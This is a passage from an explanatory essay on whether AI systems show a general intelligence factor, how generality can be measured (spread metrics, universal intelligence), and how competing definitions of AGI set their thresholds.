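The four abilities are also less certain than they appear in the table. About 94 percent of the possible scores were missing, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced different sets of abilities. To get consistent results, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the best models below the average person in fluid intelligence. Still, when the researchers withheld some of the scores, four scales predicted them far better than one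 scale did.

The contrast between puzzles and science questions affects how to interpret every factor analysis of models, because a general factor among models, like g in people, reflects only the differences between them. A group of models could therefore have a very strong general factor and still fail at something almost any person can do.

### Whether the factor predicts new tasks

If the general factor reflects something real about the models, it should predict their performance on tasks not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues tested this with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variance in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median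 of 62 percent for individual benchmarks.

This result is useful for forecasting but is a weak test of a general ability. Time horizons have grown steadily for years, so anything else that has risen steadily, including release date, would predict them fairly well. A stricter test would compare models of about the same age and size.

Kearns came closer to such a test. He left out each of his 19 groups of questions in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and predicted the scores of the best fifth of models on the missing group. Ability estimates from his statistical model, which takes the size of the AI models into account, predicted these scores more accurately than principal components did. This suggests that shared abilities carry over to new questions, but a plain general component wasn't the best way to measure them. All 19 groups came from the same benchmark, so the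 new questions were not very different from the old ones.

Haznitrama and colleagues used less familiar tests, adapted from neuropsychology. Ten models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But scores on the picture matrix puzzles correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09. Matrix puzzles load highly on g in people, but they may be only weakly related to the general factor among models. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the failures came from misreading the pictures.

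The main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Release date | Model size | Near-copies | Prediction of unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Not controlled | Compared afterwards | Not controlled | Not tested |
| Ilić and Gignac | Not controlled | Compared afterwards | Removed many | Not tested |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported | Mixed results in ten models |
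| Epoch AI, components | Not controlled | Not controlled | Merged settings of one model | Not tested |
| Krakauer | Removed a linear trend | Not controlled | Used major releases | Not tested |
| Kearns | Not controlled | Controlled | Not controlled | Good, within one benchmark |

No study in the table controls for release date, size and near-copies together. Controlling for all three would probably lower the correlations further. But each correction tried separately has left a clear positive manifold, so any one of these factors is unlikely to explain it entirely.

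### One ability or many at once

Epoch AI describes a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the general component. In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. Both cases would produce almost the same benchmark scores. Psychologists face a similar problem with causal g, since several theories of the mind predict the same correlations.

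AI developers have an advantage over psychologists in looking for a g factor, because they can train a model in one skill and see what else improves. Training DeepMind's AlphaGo to play Go made it better than any person at the game but gave it no other skills. By contrast, early language models were trained only to predict text from the internet, and they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

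The second component in Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would make less sense if improvement in one area reliably spread to the others. Burnell and colleagues also found that older models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. A change that raised a single underlying ability should have improved both.

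None of this is strong evidence, and both explanations can be partly true. Making a model larger seems to improve most abilities, while specialised training changes its strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they could not have practised and checking whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

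Whichever explanation is right, the strength of the factor is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to use "artificial general intelligence" to mean the positive manifold itself instead of a level of ability. Under that definition, a group of weak models could qualify. The 591 models in Ilić and Gignac's study averaged only 18 percent on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, yet their general factor was stronger than the one in people.

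Krakauer similarly proposes that if models are approaching AGI, a single component should come to account for their performance across tasks. But that component's share of the variation in performance could rise just because developers withdrew their most specialised models, even if the remaining models didn't change.

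## What it means for one system to be general

Three imaginary populations show how much g can differ from the generality of any one system. In each population, three systems take a chess test and a translation test, each scored out of 100. The table gives each system's chess score, then its translation score.

| Population | System A | System B | System C | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
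| Beginners | 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 15, 15 | 1 |
| Specialists | 95, 5 | 50, 50 | 5, 95 | −1 |
| All-rounders | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | Undefined |

A single factor explains all the differences among the beginners, so g is as strong as it can be, yet none of them can do much. The specialists have no positive manifold, because those better at chess are worse at translation. The all-rounders all get the same scores, so g can't be calculated, although this is the only population in which every system can do everything on the tests.

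A measure of generality therefore has to use one system's own results. The simplest measure, the evenness of its scores, is inadequate because a system that fails every task also has perfectly even scores, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. In pass-or-fail tests, evenness also adds no information beyond the average, because the variance of the results is p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks passed. Any two systems that pass 30 percent of the tasks have the same variance, 0.21, even if one passes the easiest tasks and the other passes a random mixture.

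### Success at each level of difficulty

Judging how general a system is requires knowing how hard the tasks are. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) note that any person, animal or machine has limited resources and so must fail at some point. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. By this definition, an assistant that handles only simple requests, but all of them, is more general than one that handles some hard requests but fails at easy ones.

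To measure this, they plot the share of tasks that a system solves at each level of difficulty. The curve usually falls from left to right, as tasks get harder. They take two numbers from it. Capability is the area under the curve. Spread measures how far the system's successes are from the ideal pattern, in which it solves everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

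In the ideal pattern, the average difficulty of the solved tasks is half the capability, so the bracket is zero. If some successes move from easy tasks to hard ones, the average difficulty and the spread both rise. Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

The four systems below each solve 50 percent of the tasks in a test. The tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 10, with the same number at every level.

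| What the system solves | Capability | Average difficulty of solved tasks | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everything above 5, nothing easier | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

The system that solves half the tasks at every level has a spread of √(5 × (2 × 5 − 5)) = 5, so its generality is 1/5, or 0.2. The system that solves everything up to 5 has no spread, so its generality is infinite. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised scale, where the system that solves everything up to 5 gets 1, the one that solves half the tasks at every level gets 0, and the one that solves only the hard tasks gets −1.

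Generality is useful in practice because it makes a system predictable. If a fully general system solves a task of difficulty 4, its user can rely on it for anything easier. If a system instead solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty, knowing that a task is easy doesn't help the user predict whether the system will solve it. Two fully general systems are also easy to compare, because the more capable one can do everything the other can.

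Two very different systems could have the same curve. A system that is expert in half the subjects and ignorant of the rest could solve half the tasks at every level, as could a system with an even chance on every task. Both would have a spread of 5. A generality score also applies only to the tasks in the test. A chess program that solved all chess problems up to a certain difficulty would be fully general on a test of chess problems, so the tester has to choose a wide enough variety of tasks.

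### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to existing test results and some new ones. They looked at what people, animals and programs could already do, not at how efficiently they learned. Some of the average scores on the normalised scale were:

| Test | Who took it | Average generality |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 |
| Finding the best route through a maze | 496 people | 0.31 |
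| Continuing series of letters | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 |
| Recognising objects in distorted pictures | People, macaques and six kinds of neural network | 0.54 |
| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | 0.74 |

The maze test is a real case of generality without much g. No single factor accounted for more than about 12 percent of the variance in people's results, so the test had hardly any general factor. Yet some of the 496 people were very general, solving nearly all the mazes up to their own limit. About 13 percent had scores below zero, meaning they tended to do better on the harder mazes. They may have used strategies that suited only certain layouts.

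In the letter series, such as a, d, g, j (where the answer is m), two of the programs looked only for regular steps through the alphabet. They were very capable, because some difficult series follow that kind of pattern, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed on simple series of other kinds. In another test, people and simple learning programs had to work out how to earn rewards. The two groups had similar capability, but the learning programs were more general.

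People had the highest generality and the highest capability on the distorted pictures. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60 percent, and none of the neural networks did. The rats had to identify new odours after smelling up to 71 others. Most of them did about equally well however many odours they had to remember, so the number of odours was a poor predictor of success. Researchers usually assume instead that a rat does well until its memory is full and then fails.

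The scores in the table come from different tests with different measures of difficulty, so they don't show that orangutans are more general than people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty for the orangutans' tasks, so they derived one from the animals' own results. A task then counts as easy if most of the group did well on it, which by itself makes members of the group look general. Deriving difficulty this way also makes an individual's score depend on the population again, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

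Even independent measures of difficulty can disagree. In one analysis, 419 programs classified 150 iris flowers by species from the sizes of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By this measure, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. When they instead rated each flower by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it, the correlation for the same programs and flowers was 0.11.

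The problem is larger when people and machines take the same test, because they find different tasks hard. If difficulty means difficulty for people, AI systems often succeed on hard tasks and fail on easy ones, so they don't look very general. If it means the amount of computation a task takes, people struggle with some easy tasks, such as long multiplications that a calculator does instantly. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, perhaps based on the resources a task requires, but nobody has yet developed one that covers all tasks.

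### Measuring generality without intelligence

None of these calculations assumes that an underlying intelligence produces the scores. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers should drop the idea of intelligence and measure only generality. Part of their evidence is that people don't always prefer to use the models that score higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many researchers treat as a test of intelligence.

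Dhar and colleagues say current testing assumes that AI systems should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores (realism). They think researchers need only generality. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three games. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", which Dhar and colleagues say can't capture the conflicting demands of the three games.

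Dhar and colleagues represent athletic intelligence as a list of numbers that determines the robot's performance in each game. Such a list always exists, because a list of the robot's three scores would qualify. The idea of an underlying ability is definite only if a few numbers have to account for performance on many tasks. Factor analysts test that claim, and the example doesn't refute it.

Their mathematics has bigger problems. They first define a model's generality as its average score across all tasks. A page later they reject averages, because two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones. They then adopt the 2021 idea of spread but write down a different formula, which measures how far a model's successes are from their own average difficulty. The two formulas give very different results:

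| What the system solves | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Everything up to 10 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Half the tasks at every level up to 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Only the tasks between 5 and 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

In Dhar and colleagues' formula, low spread is supposed to mean high generality, but the results contradict the formula's stated purpose. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets a lower generality score than one that solves only half of them, and a system that solves only the hard tasks gets the same score as one that solves only the easy ones.

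They could repair this by using the original formula, and their main point would still hold. A tester can measure how widely and reliably a system performs without deciding whether intelligence is real. But the tester still has to decide which tasks to include, how much each should count and how to rate their difficulty. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing. Deciding what the sample should represent is much the same as deciding which tasks matter for intelligence.

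The idea of an underlying ability may also be useful because a general score can partly predict how models will do on tasks they haven't been tested on. Dhar and colleagues show that testing a model on more tasks gives a more accurate estimate of its average. Under their assumptions, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred tasks give a tenth of the error of one task. The estimate applies to new tasks only if they come from the same source as the old ones. Testing a model on many office tasks would not help much in predicting how it would do in a laboratory.

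### No free lunch

Some argue that no system can be general, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. The taste depends only on the kind. A learner has tried six kinds, all of them bad, and has to predict the taste of the other two.

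One natural prediction is that both will be bad. A contrarian learner might predict that both will be tasty, precisely because everything so far was bad. There are four possibilities for the two untried bowls:

| The truth | Score for predicting "both bad" | Score for predicting "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 100% | 0% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 50% |
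| Both are tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A learner that predicts one of each also averages 50 percent. Whatever a learner predicts, one possibility matches both predictions, two match one, and one matches neither. This holds however the first six bowls tasted, so every learner averages 50 percent over all 256 ways the eight kinds could taste. Tasting a seventh bowl does not raise that average.

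The average treats all 256 possibilities as equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption makes each kind's taste in effect a separate coin toss, so six bad bowls are no evidence about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe it as an assumption that learning is impossible. If hot oatmeal tends to taste like other hot oatmeal, the possibilities aren't equally likely and some learners do better than others.

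They accept the weaker conclusion that a method that uses only data must have some built-in bias about what to expect, because a learner with no expectations would have no reason to choose one prediction over another. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) similarly emphasizes that how well a learner does on new cases depends on how closely its assumptions match the real world. The theorem rules out a mind that would do well in every conceivable world, but a mind could still do well at nearly everything in a world with regular patterns.

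### Whether people are general

This argument became a public quarrel in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and that the concept was "complete BS". He said that people think of themselves as general but are highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the remarks and the reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

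In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors, led by Judah Goldfeder, set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the field's goal. They argue that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive. Walking and seeing feel easy because people are specialised for them, although both are hard for machines. Chess feels hard, yet it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better than any person. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots.

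Goldfeder and his co-authors add an argument from limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and with infinitely many tasks the share falls to zero. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though they present it as a version of the theorem, and it assumes that tasks can't share what a system learns. A child who learns to read doesn't need to learn again for history or chemistry. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, though it can do harm when the tasks conflict.

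Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, because they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. He acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that they had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

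Goldfeder and his co-authors answer that, even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

The Turing-machine argument is weak evidence of generality. A phone's processor is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of a chess program. But if the program examined a million positions per move and the person spent one minute on each, working day and night, a single move would take almost two years. People want to know what a mind can do or learn in a reasonable time.

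But LeCun's side sets a standard that is too high to be useful. Most possible problems have no pattern. Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million kinds of case, and for almost every way of labelling them, the only way to know the answers is to memorise them one by one. A mind loses nothing of value by being unable to learn such lists. If generality required learning them, people, crows and chess programs would all fail, and we could no longer use the word to describe the differences between them. The online essay *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* takes the more sensible view that generality comes in degrees. People can learn to solve far more kinds of problem than Deep Blue could, even though they can't learn to do everything.

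The Carlsen example also confuses capability with generality. A person who can do a little of everything but nothing superbly has low capability and high generality, so losing to a computer doesn't by itself make anyone a specialist. It would if chess at that level were an easy task. Goldfeder and his co-authors think it is easy, because it takes little computation compared with seeing or walking, while Hassabis judges people by what they have learned and invented. They therefore disagree partly about how to judge a task's difficulty, which is also the unsolved problem in measuring generality.

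### Universal intelligence

Hassabis contrasted general intelligence with universal intelligence, for which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed the definitions they had collected into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

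An environment is anything that an agent can act in and get rewards from. One of their examples is a game in which two coins are tossed again and again, and the player keeps them after correctly guessing the number of heads. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice if they aren't and change the guess. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and limit the total reward available in each to 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then:

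Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum runs over all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has about 1 in a million.

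An agent that plays perfect chess and does nothing else can score far lower than a crude learner that repeats whatever was rewarded before. If chess takes 20 bits to describe and a game of finding which button gives a reward takes 5 (the real figures would be larger), the chess program earns the full reward of 1 in chess, which adds about 0.000001 to its score. The learner earns 0.6 in the button game, which has a weight of 1/32, so this adds about 0.019. By this measure, the learner is almost 20,000 times more intelligent. Legg and Hutter also rank a learner of this kind above Deep Blue. Agents that remember more or plan a step further ahead generally score higher still.

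The unequal weights get round the no-free-lunch theorem. In the oatmeal example, "all eight kinds are bad" is a simpler description than one with exceptions. If that possibility has a 70 percent chance and each of the other three has 10 percent, the learner that predicts "both bad" can expect to be right 80 percent of the time and the contrarian only 20 percent. Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally anyway, because there are infinitely many of them and they can't all have the same share of a finite total. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a bias towards simplicity lets one method succeed in every domain of interest, without special knowledge of each.

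The case for this bias is that people treat it as part of being intelligent. Anyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits those four numbers but continues with 58, and nobody would consider that a better answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. A preference for simple explanations has served science well in this world, but an agent in a world without simple patterns would gain nothing from it.

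Nobody can calculate the weights exactly. To be sure of finding the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to try every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of these in advance. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition. A practical test could sample environments at random and weight them by the lengths of the programs that describe them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a test, which they say is not straightforward.

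A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. If that language had the rules of chess built in, describing chess might take 2 bits instead of 20. Chess would then have a weight of 1/4, and the chess program would score 0.25, compared with the crude learner's 0.019. Switching machines can change an environment's complexity by only a limited number of bits, but the 18-bit change here is enough to reverse the ranking.

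The choice of machine matters less for a system that only predicts. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when such a system predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, a different machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. A system that acts has no such guarantee, since one bad action can cut it off from rewards or from the evidence that would correct it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter was criticising his own earlier definition. He and Legg had acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the rankings, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. However, judging which machines are simple also requires a standard, and Leike notes that choosing a natural machine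 by comparing it with another only moves the choice to that other machine.

The emphasis on simplicity can also seem excessive. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Most tasks people would want an AI system to do, such as running a hospital ward, surely take far more than 100 bits to describe.

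Legg and Hutter expected people to score well in extremely simple environments but were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They thought a person's universal intelligence might not be much higher than that of some learning algorithms. If so, LeCun would be right that people are specialists by this standard. Hassabis could agree, since he claimed only that people are general.

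## How definitions of AGI set a threshold

Generality comes in degrees, but a company that announces an AGI is claiming that its system has passed a particular point. Anyone who defines AGI has to choose that point by answering several questions:

- Which tasks count?
- Which people should the system match?
- How well must it do, and on how many of the tasks?
- Must it be able to learn new tasks, or only perform ones it already knows?
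- May it use tools, such as a search engine?
- Does it need a body?

Whether a system meets a threshold can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose one in ten adults in a country knows French, and an AI system writes French better than 40 percent of them. It also outperforms the 90 percent of adults who can't write French at all, so it writes French better than 94 percent of all adults. The system is below the median for French speakers but near the top of the whole adult population.

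Even the word "most" is ambiguous. A bookkeeper might have ten tasks, nine of which take six minutes a day each, while the tenth takes seven hours. A system that can do only the nine short tasks can do most of the bookkeeper's tasks but less than an hour of the day's work.

Three well-known definitions of AGI set the threshold differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called the Levels of AGI in *Position* (2023) and revised it in September 2025. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they measure with a score out of 100.

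| | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most economically valuable work | Most cognitive tasks | Tests of ten cognitive abilities |
| People | "Humans" | Adults who have the relevant skill | A well-educated adult |
| Level | Better than the humans | Five levels, the highest being better than everyone | Full marks for every ability |
| Learning | No mention | Necessary | Necessary |
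| Tools | No mention | Depends on the task | No substitute for a missing ability |
| Body | No mention | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Other definitions are based only on learning. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's definition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and people already measure economic value. But the charter doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. He points out that employers don't hire at random, so the fair comparison is with people who specialise in the job.

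It is also unclear whether the work includes physical labor. Taken literally, the definition would probably require robots that can build houses and care for patients. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. They also object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system might be able to do valuable work that it isn't legally allowed to do. They would still call such a system an AGI, because they think a definition should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it.

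A financial test would be easier to apply. The Decoder reported that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI adds to the charter's definition a requirement that the systems be able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Financial returns have little to do with generality. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A completely general system might also earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

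OpenAI now seems less attached to a threshold. According to Scientific American, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles focus less on the future and more on the present than its charter did.

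### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues modelled their scale on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. They rate a system separately for performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. A program can therefore reach the highest level of performance and still be narrow:

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
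|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

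In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because they wrote short essays competently but were poor at most other tasks. The 2025 revision kept this rating and listed no general system at a higher level. Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to Competent AGI, but that OpenAI's is closer to Exceptional AGI (the fourth level, called "Virtuoso" before the revision). People who talk about AGI may therefore mean performance at the 50th percentile or at the 99th.

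Competent AGI is a higher standard than it sounds. No one person is as good as the median professional at radiology, translation and tax advice, let alone at most cognitive tasks. A system that met the standard would do a wider range of tasks well than any person ever has.

Morris and colleagues don't always apply the standard. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. By their definition, they should have compared it with people who can draw.

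"Levels of AGI" also leaves open how many tasks a system must master. Its scale requires "most" tasks, but the paper later says the share should probably be very high, though below 100 percent, without giving a figure. It adds that a system can be shown not to be an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. A system that fails at a tenth of ordinary tasks could therefore meet the "most" requirement and still be ruled out by the tasks it fails.

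Ryan Burnell, who had earlier looked for factors in the scores of 29 language models, led a follow-up at DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It proposes testing systems on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Researchers would then report the percentage of these adults that the system beats on each faculty, without combining the ten results.

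This comparison group sets a lower threshold than skilled adults do, but few people would be at least average at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. The positive manifold therefore makes all-round competence much more common, though still unusual.

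### Bodies and tools

Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI. Mitchell objects that cognitive work can't be cleanly separated from physical and social work. A plumber tracing a leak, for instance, reasons about pipes while feeling for damp and asking the tenant when it started. Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world.

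The boundary is also blurred in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills but award a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their list of faculties. Some computer-based jobs also depend heavily on other people. Todd lists tasks that AI systems still did badly in early 2026, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it.

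Researchers can still list tasks that don't require a body. But to do so they have to split many jobs into parts, and a system that passes a test on each part may not be able to do the whole job.

Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its harness and any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge the odd consequence that a better harness makes a model more intelligent, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer test its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest at least giving the same tools to the people in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues similarly think it would be more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety technology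 than with one who has none.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, as they regard internet search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory. Researchers who want to know what the model lacks have good reason to care about this, even if employers who only want correct answers do not need to.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their ten abilities from CHC theory, the psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total, and a system needs 100 percent to count as an AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

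| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
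| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has several parts, which are marked separately. GPT-5's 7 percent for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction (2), planning (1) and understanding other people's beliefs (2), half marks for finding rules from examples (2 out of 4), and nothing for adaptation (0 out of 1).

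Adaptation means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, which the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures. Yet in Haznitrama and colleagues' version of that test, GPT-5 did about as well as people. The two results may differ because of the instructions or the model's settings. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available. They accept that graders may reach different totals.

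The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. Its tests include remembering the gist of a story or film after a delay and following a user's preferences in later conversations without a reminder. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that developers stopped changing the models' internal values after training, so the models learned nothing lasting from use. A model could refer to earlier parts of a long conversation, but it started afresh in the next one. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, thought this problem needed a breakthrough, whereas ordinary engineering would probably solve the others. He gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

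These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published scores for any 2026 model. Early that year, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory if it had a good harness, but would not reach 100 percent.

### What the total hides

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so a system that scores zero in one area keeps its points from the other nine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calls this property compensability, because strengths in some areas make up for weaknesses in others. It proposes kinds of average that penalize low scores more heavily.

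One of these is the geometric mean. To calculate it for ten scores, multiply them together and take the tenth root. For GPT-5, the product is

9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 0

so the geometric mean is 0 percent, despite the total of 57. If the score for memory storage rises from 0 to 1, the product becomes 7,257,600. Its tenth root is about 4.9 out of 10, or 49 percent. The harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score for each ability, penalises low scores even more. Here is what happens to GPT-5's result if only memory storage improves:

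| Memory storage (out of 10) | Sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| 10 | 67% | 61% | 55% |

The total score can too easily hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 percent even if it had no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

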